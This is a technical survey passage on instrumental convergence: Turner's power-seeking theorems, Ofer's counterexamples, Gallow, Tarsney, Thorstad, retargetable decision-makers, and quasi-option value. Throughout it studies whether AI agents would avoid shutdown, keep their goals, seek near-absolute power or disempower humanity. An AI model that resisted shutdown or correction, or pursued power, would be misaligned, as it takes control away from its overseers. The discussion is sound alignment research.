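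Ofer answered with a different permutation. Suppose each state's description records whether the vase is broken, and we swap "broken" and "intact" in every state. Each reward function that favours keeping the vase intact becomes one that favours breaking it, and functions that don't depend on the vase stay the same. If the two groups that do depend on the vase are the same size, then most reward functions either favour breaking it or don't depend on it.

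Turner said he understood Ofer's reasoning, and narrowed the claim. He had meant only that most agents do not break the vase immediately. They might well break it eventually, he said, depending on how finely the model divides the final states and how many of them have a broken vase. Ofer doubted the narrower claim for the same reason as before. Turner objected that Ofer's swap was too loose, because matching one set of states with another isn't enough for an argument that covers all discount rates. Ofer replied that the swap was not meant as an application of the paper's theorems, and asked whether the narrower claim was supposed to hold as γ approaches 1.

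A small example helps distinguish these claims. The agent begins in Start, where a vase is intact. It can break the vase and enter the terminal state Broken, or leave it alone and enter Intact. From Intact, it can stay forever or break the vase and enter Broken. We draw the rewards of Intact and Broken independently from the same continuous distribution.

If Broken has the higher reward, the agent does best to go there at once, since holding only delays that reward. If Intact has the higher reward, the agent holds and never breaks the vase. So at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, half of random agents break the vase immediately and half never do. In this world, Turner's narrower claim gives no more than a tie. Under average reward, the delay doesn't lower the average, so holding is optimal or tied for every agent. Half of them need to hold, and the other half are indifferent.

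Holding adds the option of breaking the vase later, as Turner argued, but no reward function makes that option strictly best. The option is therefore dominated and can't create a strict majority under Proposition 6.9. One of the proposition's conditions also fails. An agent that holds can still reach Broken, so the states reachable after the two actions overlap.

Turner's claim holds up better if breaking the vase later leads to a different terminal state from breaking it now, perhaps because the robot has moved on and the pieces lie somewhere else. The two actions then lead to separate states, and breaking later is strictly best for some reward functions. With uniform rewards, the share of agents that hold is 1/2 + γ/6, the same as the share that avoid End in the five-state graph. The majority for holding exists only because the model treats an early break and a late break as different outcomes.

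Having more intact outcomes also makes an optimal policy more likely to preserve the vase. Suppose the vase can end up intact on a shelf, on a table or in a cupboard, and each counts as a separate lasting state. If the agent can go directly from Start to any lasting state, intact or broken, then at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 it goes straight to the one with the highest reward.

| Lasting states with the vase intact | Lasting states with the vase broken | Share of random agents that break it at once |
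|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5/7 |

Under average reward, holding is still optimal or tied for every agent in all five cases, if the agent can get from any intact state to every other lasting state. With discounting, the result depends on how many outcomes each side has. The last row shows the fork with five outcomes against two, but with the broken vase on the larger side. If a model records where each piece of the vase lies, and the agent can arrange the pieces as it likes, broken states may greatly outnumber intact ones, in which case most random agents would break the vase.

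### Agents that do not care about the vase

These shares don't account for an agent that is indifferent to the vase. In the small world, indifference means that Intact and Broken have exactly the same reward, which has probability zero when we draw the two rewards independently from a continuous distribution. But the goals people actually give robots, such as waiting at the coffee machine, don't depend on most of the objects in the room.

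For such an agent, incidental differences such as the length of a route determine whether it takes an irreversible step. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step at the coffee machine and nothing elsewhere. It can get there in two steps by knocking the vase over, or in four by walking round it. With γ at 0.9, the first route has a discounted return of 8.1 and the second about 6.6. The robot breaks the vase for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, even though it has no preference for broken vases. Under average reward both routes are optimal, so the robot still has no reason to prefer walking round the vase.

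Counting over an orbit doesn't determine what these agents do, because permuting the rewards usually turns a goal that doesn't depend on the vase into one that does. For example, suppose an agent can settle in either of two places, with the vase intact or broken in each, which makes four lasting states. A goal that depends only on place gives 1 to both states at one place and 0 to both at the other. Only two of the six ways to assign two 1s to four states are goals of this kind, so a majority of the six could consist entirely of goals that depend on the vase.

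### What counts as a separate outcome

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the MDP, so we can't change the prediction just by describing the world differently, although the table makes it look as though we could. Turner once accepted the opposing argument, which is that what looks to us like one state might really be a million. Most optimal policies would then head towards it, because the agent would have millions of choices about where to end up.

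This is convincing for a video game, whose program fixes which configurations are distinct. For the vase, it makes the choice of model less arbitrary, but we still have to know the robot's design to say what most reward functions favour. A robot that registers only "broken" or "intact" has fewer broken states than one that registers the position of every piece.

Ofer raised a more radical version of the worry. Adding a log of all past actions to the description of each state turns the state graph into a tree with the same number of branches at every point. The log only gets longer, so the agent can never return to an earlier state, and every step is irreversible. Yet if rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER, because the tree looks the same from every point. Ofer called the new environment functionally equivalent to the original. The view in *MDPs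 are not subjective* implies that the tree would be the right model only for an agent whose own implementation or task includes such a log.

### Ghosts that move at random

Chance causes a different problem, because the Pac-Man argument relied on the player being able to reach some other resting state for certain. Ofer imagined a version in which at least one ghost always moves at random. If the player dies immediately, the game stays in one particular final configuration, but if the player survives for now, no policy can guarantee any particular final configuration, because the configuration includes the ghosts' positions. Relabelling states can't turn a pattern with all its weight on one state into a pattern spread over several, so the copy that Theorem 6.13 requires doesn't exist. The corollary about avoiding any single resting place doesn't apply either.

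This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the real game because, as Ofer noted, ghosts move at random only when they are frightened, and frightened ghosts can't kill the player. But the problem is general. In another of Ofer's examples, one action kills the agent with probability 0.7515746. If that exact probability never occurs after the alternative action, there is again no copy, no matter how many outcomes that action allows.

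Turner replied that the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetries. He sketched a rough argument but gave no proof. When rewards are uniform, he expected the probability that an action is optimal to change smoothly as the available visit distributions change.

We can test this on a fork with a small slip. The agent can settle at End for certain, or it can aim for X or Y and land in the other one with probability ε. With uniform rewards, the share of agents that avoid End under average reward is

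2/3 − ε/3,

for ε up to 1/2. A slip of 1 per cent leaves it at about 66 per cent and a slip of 10 per cent at about 63, so the share does change smoothly, as Turner expected.

The guarantee for every orbit is more fragile. Suppose two of the three states have reward 1 and the third has reward 0. Without a slip, End is never strictly better, since it ties in two of the three arrangements and loses in the other. With a slip, when End has reward 1, choosing it yields 1, while aiming for the other state with reward 1 yields only 1 − ε. End is then strictly better in two of the three arrangements, no matter how small ε is.

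Each of those agents gains only ε by choosing End. If the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 instead, the two-to-one majority against End holds for any slip probability below 1/2. Ofer was therefore right that a little randomness can stop the theorem from applying to an environment, and in this fork Turner was right that it barely changes what most agents do.

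## Does the result hold for other models of random goals?

All the theorems so far assume that a goal gives each state a reward and that the agent adds up the rewards over time. Two philosophers have asked what most agents would do without these assumptions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with random goals tend to favour acts that leave them more choices later, but he denies that this makes them likely to protect their lives or gather resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he proves that no measure of power can rank all the options an agent might face.

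### A random utility for every world

Gallow's model has a finite number of worlds, each of which is a way things might turn out for all the agent knows. We draw each world's utility independently from a continuous distribution, and these distributions are all symmetric about the same average. Gallow usually makes the worlds detailed enough to record which act the agent chose, so no world can follow from two different acts. The agent can then care about the act itself. For example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize resources.

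Under these assumptions, if two acts have different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. Any utility function that makes act A better than act B can be reflected about the average, so that a world 3 points above it moves to 3 points below. The reflected function makes B better than A, and it is exactly as likely as the original.

This is consistent with the fork with End and Junction, where two thirds of random agents chose Junction. The fork offers three complete plans, which are to settle at End, at X or at Y. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, and two of the three begin by going to Junction.

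When there are three or more acts, it also matters how much each leaves to chance. If the utilities follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the expected utility of act A varies across random agents with standard deviation

σ√(Σ P(w)²),

where P(w) is the probability of world w if the agent does A, and the sum runs over all worlds. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. An average of four random numbers tends to be closer to the middle than a single one, so the uncertain act is less likely to be the best of several, and also less likely to be the worst.

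Suppose one of three acts leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is almost exactly average for every agent, while the results of the other two are certain. The uncertain act is best only if both of the others are below average, which happens for a quarter of agents. Each of the others is best for three eighths. Gallow proves that each of three acts must be best for at least a quarter of agents, and that with n acts the minimum share is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

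Gallow doubts that this bias has much to do with power. For instance, an agent that improves its own intelligence may find it harder to predict what it will do afterwards, so the improvement could leave more to chance.

### Prizes and Russian roulette

The bias towards later choices appears in a game with a series of prizes. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Gallow calls the agent "incredibly likely to wait on day 1" but gives no figure. The game has the same structure as Ofer's row of states, in which the agent can stay or move on but never go back. With n prizes whose utilities we draw independently from the same continuous distribution, the share of random agents that wait on the first day is therefore

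(n − 1)/n,

which is 99 per cent for a hundred prizes.

Gallow argues for the bias under two theories of how a rational agent chooses over time. A resolute chooser picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, and all but one of the plans begin by waiting. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will prefer later, so it compares today's prize with the best remaining prize. The size of the bias can differ between the two theories, but in this game both give the formula above.

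In Gallow's model, most agents with random goals wait, even though waiting is irreversible. This is consistent with the MDP results, where the bias is towards having more options, whether or not the agent can undo its choice.

An agent deciding whether to change its own goals faces a similar choice. In Gallow's example, it can adopt new goals that will make it choose a, which leads to one particular world, or keep its current goals and choose between a and b, which gets it the better of two worlds. Gallow concludes that more than half of random agents keep their goals, and the share is two thirds when utilities are independent and identically distributed. He considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would want.

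He doesn't accept that random agents would tend to favor survival, and gives Russian roulette as a counter-example. At each stage, the agent can stop and be sure to live, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. In a game of up to n rounds, only one of the n + 1 possible plans begins by stopping, so if random agents were equally likely to choose each plan, n/(n + 1) of them would play the first round.

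The plans are not quite equally likely, because the longer ones leave more to chance. If the game allows two rounds and the utilities follow the same normal distribution, about 64 per cent of random agents play the first round, rather than the 67 per cent expected if the plans were equally likely. This model treats death as an outcome with a random utility, like any other, and the extra choice after surviving is enough to make most agents play. A bias towards acts that may lead to more choices is therefore different from a bias towards ensuring survival.

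Gallow distinguishes resources that would be useful to have from resources that are worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes a lot of time and they would probably fail. He also questions whether an agent would have more choices in a world without humans, since other agents "tend to force more decisions". Even if random goals make an act more likely than its alternatives, the act can still be very unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

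### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about how the goals are distributed. In his model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and the branch is random at others, until the path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries. Every move is irreversible because no path returns to an earlier point, and moves differ only in which lotteries they leave available.

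Tarsney scales utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and places three conditions on their distribution. First, swapping utilities between outcomes, as when generating an orbit, must not change how likely a utility function is. Second, every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability. Third, functions that give every outcome the same utility must have probability zero, so that the agent almost surely cares about something. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the utilities to be independent, and he allows distributions in which most outcomes are good and a few are terrible.

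Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. In the weakest, a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the one with more power as the other. In the second it is strictly more likely to, and in the strongest it is almost certain to. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Which claims hold depends on what "more power" means, and Tarsney considers four definitions.

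| Position T gives more power than position S if | Random agents choose T |
|---|---|
| T offers every lottery that S offers, and others | strictly more often than S |
| every lottery that S offers lies in the interior of T's set | almost always |
| T offers every lottery that S offers, and others, after we relabel the outcomes | at least as often as S |
| every lottery that S offers lies in the interior of T's set after we relabel the outcomes | strictly more often than S |

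The interior condition means that T offers all the lotteries close to any lottery in S. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others can therefore improve on its best lottery in S by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it will accept some risk or loss to get to T instead of S. If T merely contains S, the agent's favourite lottery may already be in S, and then the agent would accept no risk or loss to get the extra ones.

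Tarsney uses these results to defend survival as a convergent goal. Once an agent has been destroyed, only one lottery over outcomes is left. If it survives, it could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others as well. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

Whether Gallow would accept the argument depends on how finely we divide outcomes. In his detailed worlds, being destroyed and being alive but idle are different outcomes, and an agent might prefer either. No lottery is then available under both acts, so the two definitions that don't relabel outcomes never apply to a choice between acts. Survival is a safe bet in Tarsney's sense only if we assume that the agent has no intrinsic preference about whether it survives.

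### Choices that power cannot rank

None of the four definitions ranks every pair of positions. Tarsney proves that no definition can, if random agents must be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position. His proof uses two positions that appeal to different kinds of agent. With four outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

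An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, so its expected utility is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Nearly all random agents therefore choose the first position if nearly all are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's three conditions, so those conditions don't determine which position has more power.

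The choice between End and a coin toss over X and Y depends on the distribution in the same way. Gallow's assumptions make an agent equally likely to prefer either one, because he requires the distribution of each utility to be symmetric about the average. His result that any two acts are evenly matched therefore depends on this symmetry, which ignorance of an agent's goals doesn't by itself justify.

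Tarsney thinks this incompleteness matters less if an agent could get absolute power, by which he means the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position can be better for any agent. If we scale utilities so that the agent's best outcome is 1 and failure is 0, the agent will try for absolute power whenever its chance of success exceeds the expected utility of its best alternative. An agent whose best alternative is worth 0.95 needs a better than 95 per cent chance of success, but one whose best alternative is worth 0.05 will try if its chance is just over 5 per cent.

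Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously as the available lotteries change. But Tarsney concedes that convergence may reveal "relatively little" about what future AI agents will do if they live in a world with many competing powers, as people do now. He also notes that one agent can gain power in his sense without anyone else losing it. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. He leaves open when an agent would benefit from taking power away from others.

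### Utilities over whole histories

The results are the same if we count preference orderings instead of utility functions. An agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Relabelling the outcomes then relabels the agent's preference ordering in the same way. In the fork, End comes first in two of the six strict orderings of End, X and Y, which again gives one third. However, the results do depend on what kind of thing the agent's preferences are about.

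Suppose a robot has preferences over complete histories, which record every action it took and everything it observed. It first decides whether to switch itself off or stay on, then presses one of two buttons on each of nine steps. If it is on, one button lights a red lamp and the other a green lamp. If it is off, no lamp lights, but the history still records which button it chose. There are therefore 2⁹ = 512 possible histories after each initial choice. If we draw a utility for each history independently from the same continuous distribution, switching off is optimal for half of the random utility functions.

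Now suppose the robot cares only about the sequence of lights it observes. Switching off leads to one sequence, in which the lamps stay dark, and staying on leads to 512, so only one random agent in 513 switches off. If the robot cares only about the last light, switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leads to two, so a third of random agents switch off. The robot and its surroundings are the same in all three cases, but the share of random agents that stay on changes from 1/2 to 512/513 to 2/3 as we change what the utility depends on.

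More generally, in a deterministic environment with k actions at each of T steps, every first action is followed by kᵀ⁻¹ histories, so each is optimal for exactly 1/k of random agents. This is true even of an action that destroys half the world. For the same reason, adding a log of past actions to each state, as Ofer suggested, gave every state the same POWER.

This depends on the model letting a switched-off robot "choose" actions that have no effect. If a switched-off robot can't act at all, switching off leads to one history again and almost every random agent stays on. Exact equality also depends on chance affecting each action in the same way. Suppose one action leads to a choice between two histories, and another leads to a coin toss and then a choice between two histories, with a different pair for each result. With independent uniform utilities, both actions have an average value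 of 2/3. But about 53 per cent of random agents (19/36) prefer the action without the coin toss, even though it leads to two possible histories and the other leads to four. This is a case of Gallow's bias towards leaving less to chance.

An agent with random utilities over histories would look aimless. It might press red, red, green, red because it values that exact sequence. Any sequence of actions in a deterministic environment is optimal for some such utility function, for example one that gives 1 to the resulting history and 0 to all others. So to predict that most agents keep their options open, we must assume both that they maximise expected utility and that they care more about results they can reach in several ways, such as which light is on at the end, than about the exact steps along the way.

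### Agents that do not optimise

So far, every agent has picked the option with the highest expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop this assumption. They describe a decision procedure by the probability that it chooses from a given set of outcomes. This probability can depend on a parameter, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if the same swap of outcomes turns every parameter that makes it more likely to choose from A than from B into one that makes it more likely to choose from B than from A.

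The orbit argument then works as before, since each parameter that favours A has its own partner that favours B. If there are n suitable swaps and they never lead to the same parameter twice, parameters that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. This settles whether a million swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one, which Turner and colleagues had left open.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man in which the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table shows how many of the six assignments make survival more likely than death.

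| How the agent chooses | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Each outcome with a probability that rises exponentially with its utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
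| Always death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the worst outcome survives just as often as one that seeks the best. Both tend to survive because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die, so the tendency isn't evidence of a desire to live. Only the last procedure can't be retargeted, because it ignores its parameter and always chooses the smaller set. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if the larger set contains enough relabelled copies of the smaller one.

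The answer again depends on whether the parameter applies to actions or to their results. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and suppose that the agent will die unless its first action is to climb down a ladder. If rewards are assigned at random to the five possible actions, the agent usually dies, because four of the five lead to death. If the rewards depend on where the agent ends up, most reward functions favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over actions seems less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes, but is also less useful.

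Turner and Tadepalli then consider trained agents, though they argue from the structure of the game and do not train any. When the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room, whichever reward of this kind is chosen. An algorithm that explores further could learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword were worth more than the key in the first room. They conjecture that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method can teach many different tasks. If so, the tendency to keep options open would strengthen as AI systems become more capable.

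### From random goals to trained systems

All these results count goals or parameters, but an engineer wants to know what a particular trained system will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the counts provide little information about this. One of his examples is an agent that values its shutdown state at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown. But the agent acts on its own values, and the permutations matter only if it could easily have had one of them instead.

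Thorstad thinks that a system that learns its values often could not just as easily have learned a permuted version of them. He compares it to a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make the person a robber, but that doesn't mean the person was lucky not to be one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations favour a crime, yet the person is hardly any more likely to commit one, because the values came from a good upbringing, which didn't assign them to outcomes at random.

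Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move freely and do harmless things such as counting sheep, but which it can never leave. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. In the fork, turning End into 98 such states would make 98 per cent of random agents choose it, instead of a third. If real agents would behave this way, designers could easily keep them harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if they would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, counting states is a poor way to predict their behaviour, even in the original case with a single shutdown state.

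A defender can accept the second alternative and say we should count only differences the agent is likely to care about. That is reasonable, but then we have to know something about the agent's values before we can count, and the theorems were meant to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad also questions how much power agents would pursue. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To support fears of catastrophe, one must show that agents would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it. As evidence that language models are not so single-minded, he reports asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused. But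 a model's answer to a hypothetical question doesn't establish how it would act during a long task with real tools.

Turner and Tadepalli can answer part of the objection about permutations. Designers do change reward functions to change a system's behaviour, so a permuted reward is a possible input to a real training process. But designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them among states, and the reward need not become the system's goal. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that training on a reward doesn't ensure that a system will pursue it in new situations. As they say, it is speculation that different rewards would produce different internal goals.

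The results also don't apply to a system whose decisions can't be retargeted, as they point out, so any prediction drawn from the results depends on an assumption about how the system selects its plans. Counting plans instead of goals doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because a high share of harmful plans doesn't make a task dangerous whoever attempts it. Suppose that, of 1,000 plans that would achieve some ambitious aim, 990 would harm people. A system that picks one of these plans at random would cause harm 99 per cent of the time. But a system that rejects harmful plans and keeps searching would choose one of the other ten, or fail if it couldn't find them. The environment determines how hard it is to find a safe plan, but whether the system makes that effort depends on how it chooses.

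Tarsney accepts that he has not shown that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. He argues that convergence describes a default, which training may or may not remove, and that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He answers the suggestion that an agent might simply dislike seeking power by arguing that, if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to like seeking power.

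This defence depends on two separate probabilities. Suppose training fails to give a system the intended goal with probability q, and a share s of the systems with unintended goals resist shutdown. If the intended goal never leads to resistance, the overall probability of resistance is qs. The theorems could at most help to estimate s, and only if failed training produces something like a random goal. In an example Thorstad discusses, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys as well, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. This unintended goal is closely related to the intended one and looks nothing like a random permutation of it. Such a goal might still favour keeping options open, since an agent that wants keys can collect more if it stays switched on, but this would follow from the content of the goal rather than from a count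 of possible goals.

Some defenders argue directly from that kind of content. In the forum thread *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, a commenter proposes asking whether a system cares about what will happen in the future, instead of whether it acts like an expected utility maximiser. The AI company Anthropic trains its language models on a written constitution, and the commenter argues that this implicitly gives them a preference to remain helpful, harmless and honest. The commenter concludes that instrumental convergence follows, "at least in the absence of other" concerns that override it. This argument doesn't assume random goals, so the objection that trained goals are not random draws doesn't apply. But Thorstad's bank example is about such overriding concerns, and none of these theorems can establish how strong they are in a given system, because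 that depends on its training.

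## When should an agent that is unsure of its utility function wait?

The theorems about random goals describe agents that already know what they want. An agent that does not know which of several utility functions it should serve may find out later, which gives it a different reason to keep its options open. Waiting usually has drawbacks, though, and it has no extra value for an agent that will never find out. Economists worked out this trade-off in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land.

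### Uncertainty without learning

As in the five-state graph, an agent that expects to learn nothing acts on the average of its candidate goals. If it assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the utility functions u₁, …, uₙ, its best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of

ū = p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ.

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this fact to argue against the intuition that an agent unsure of its utility function will act conservatively until it knows more. However uncertain the agent is, it acts on the average of its possible utility functions, weighted by its beliefs, unless it expects some future observation to change those beliefs.

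The average can still favour caution. Suppose a robot can save time by knocking over a vase. The short route gains 1 point if the robot's owner cares only about speed, which has probability 0.8, and loses 3 points if the owner cares about the vase, which has probability 0.2. The average is a gain of 0.2, so the robot breaks the vase. If the possible loss were 6 points, the average would be a loss of 0.4, and the robot would go round. The permanence of the damage doesn't affect either choice. The robot would choose the same way if the mess could be cleaned up the next day and the average were the same.

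This example also shows that averaging utility functions requires a common scale. Doubling one utility function can change what an agent unsure between two goals does, even though it wouldn't change what an agent with only that goal does. Whoever builds the uncertain agent must decide how many points of speed are worth one vase, because the probabilities alone don't determine this.

Rohin Shah, replying to michaelcohen, said he talks about utility uncertainty because it describes the change to the program, which has a distribution over reward functions instead of a known one. He agreed that the change matters only while there is still something to learn. Another reader of *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* doubted that the agent would be cautious unless it had a deeper utility function that valued discovering its other one. The answer was that the agent doesn't need a deeper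 function. If it is scored on whichever candidate turns out to be correct, it has an instrumental reason to find out which one that is, because knowing helps it score well.

### Solving the button example

The agent in the button example can press now and get outcome A, or wait one period and then choose A or B, with the value of its choice multiplied by d. Here d is 0.9, and the utilities a and b are again drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

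An agent that will learn nothing should press. Pressing is worth 1/2 on average, while holding is worth only 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, because the agent makes the same choice later with no new information. An agent that will learn a and b before the period ends should hold. It can then choose the larger of the two, which averages 2/3, so holding is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, more than the 1/2 it expects from pressing now.

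A random agent already knows a and b, so it waits only if 0.9b is greater than a. For a given b, the chance of this is 0.9b. Since b averages 1/2, 45 per cent of random agents wait.

| Agent, with d = 0.9 | Pressing | Holding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, will learn nothing | 0.5 | 0.45 | Press |
| Unsure, will learn a and b in time | 0.5 | 0.6 | Hold |
| Already knows a and b | a | 0.9 × the larger of a and b | 45% hold, 55% press |

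Most random agents press, but an uncertain agent facing the same distribution should hold if it will learn its utility function in time. The 45 per cent of agents that hold gain 0.30 on average by doing so. The 55 per cent that press would have lost only about 0.06 by holding, mostly because they would still have chosen A, just a little later. The uncertain agent doesn't yet know which group it belongs to, and a 45 per cent chance of gaining 0.30 outweighs a 55 per cent chance of losing 0.06.

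In general, the learner should hold when 2d/3 is at least 1/2, so when d is at least 3/4. The share of random agents that hold is d/2, which is below half whenever d is below 1. Both kinds of agent are more willing to wait when holding keeps more outcomes available. With ten outcomes instead of two, the learner's threshold would fall to 0.55, and 81 per cent of random agents would hold at d = 0.9.

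Being able to learn adds

d × 2/3 − d × 1/2 = d/6

to the value of holding, or 0.15 at d = 0.9. Economists call this amount the quasi-option value.

### Developing or preserving land

Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. In the same year, Claude Henry similarly argued that replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages makes an irreversible project look too good compared with waiting, a result he called the irreversibility effect.

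Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. Somebody must decide whether to develop a tract of land now, later or never. Development is permanent. The benefits in the second period depend on an unknown quantity θ, which becomes known just before the second decision. Write B₁ for the benefit in the first period and B₂ for the present value of the benefit in the second, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. Preserving now is worth

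B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the owner will pick the better use after learning θ. Developing now is worth

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

with no maximum, because the owner has no second choice to make.

An analyst who ignores learning works out the average benefit of each later use and assumes that the owner will choose the use with the higher average. Fisher remarks that generations of analysts have done this, himself included. It leaves the value of developing now unchanged but makes preserving now look worse by

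E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

This difference is the quasi-option value. It can't be negative, because an owner who learns θ can always ignore it and do what the analyst assumed. This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk and the benefits are sums of money.

Suppose developing a valley brings in 10 in the first period and 50 in the second, while preserving it brings in nothing in the first. In the second period, the preserved valley is worth 90 if it holds a valuable species and 0 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Its average value, 45, is below 50, so an analyst who ignores learning expects the owner to develop in the second period anyway and sees no reason to forgo the first 10. An owner who waits and then learns whether the species is there gets 90 half the time and 50 the other half, or 70 on average, in the second period.

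| Situation | Develop now | Preserve now |
|---|---|---|
| The owner learns nothing | 60 | 50 |
| The owner learns before the second period | 60 | 70 |
| The owner learns, and can undo development for free | 80 | 70 |
| The preserved valley is worth 45 for certain | 60 | 50 |

The quasi-option value is 70 − 50 = 20, so the owner should preserve the valley if developing it now would bring in less than 20 in the first period.

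The last two rows remove irreversibility and then uncertainty, and in both cases the owner should develop now. The OECD likewise says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the analysis changes only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn occur together. An agent with no uncertainty has no reason to wait, and one that can undo its choice may as well collect the benefit now and change course later.

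The model is about money, but θ can just as well index the candidate utility functions of an uncertain agent. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) takes a related approach, valuing natural assets when future preferences are uncertain. It concludes that these values can give strong reasons for conservation and, under certain conditions, are equivalent to applying a lower discount rate to future benefits.

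Arrow and Fisher assume that information arrives with time whether or not the owner develops. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out this assumption and calls it "independent learning". If the owner can learn only by starting to develop, committing may be better than waiting.

### Three similar names

The word "quasi" distinguishes this quantity from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which concerns what people would pay for guaranteed access to a place, such as a park, that they may never visit. A risk-averse person might pay more than the average benefit, as people do for insurance. But she owes the fee whether or not she goes, which can add to her risk. Fisher reports general agreement that the older option value can be positive or negative. It depends on attitudes to risk and involves no learning over time, so willingness to pay for such access is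 not evidence that waiting has a quasi-option value.

The value of information, which is the amount by which learning improves the best available plan, is closer. In the valley, the best plan is worth 60 without learning and 70 with it, so the information is worth 10, half the quasi-option value. The other 10 only raises the value of preservation to that of developing now. The corresponding figures for the button are 0.1 and 0.15.

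Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the value of information is distinct from quasi-option value and can't exceed it in a choice between full development and none, because learning improves only one of the two plans. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need changing when the owner can choose any level of development in between.

A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't show that the agent should wait. When d is 0.7, the learner in the button example has a quasi-option value of about 0.12, but holding is worth only 0.47 in total, so the learner should press. The information is worth nothing to the learner because it would press either way. The quasi-option value is a correction to add to the value of waiting before comparing waiting with acting.

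Dixit and Pindyck developed a similar theory for firms, in which the chance to invest later resembles a financial option. Consider a factory that costs 80 to build and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for 10 this year, and from next year it will sell for either 15 or 5 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the average income is worth 110 today, so building now gives an average profit of 30. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its average profit is worth about 38.6 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable on average. The chance to postpone is worth 8.6, the difference between the two profits.

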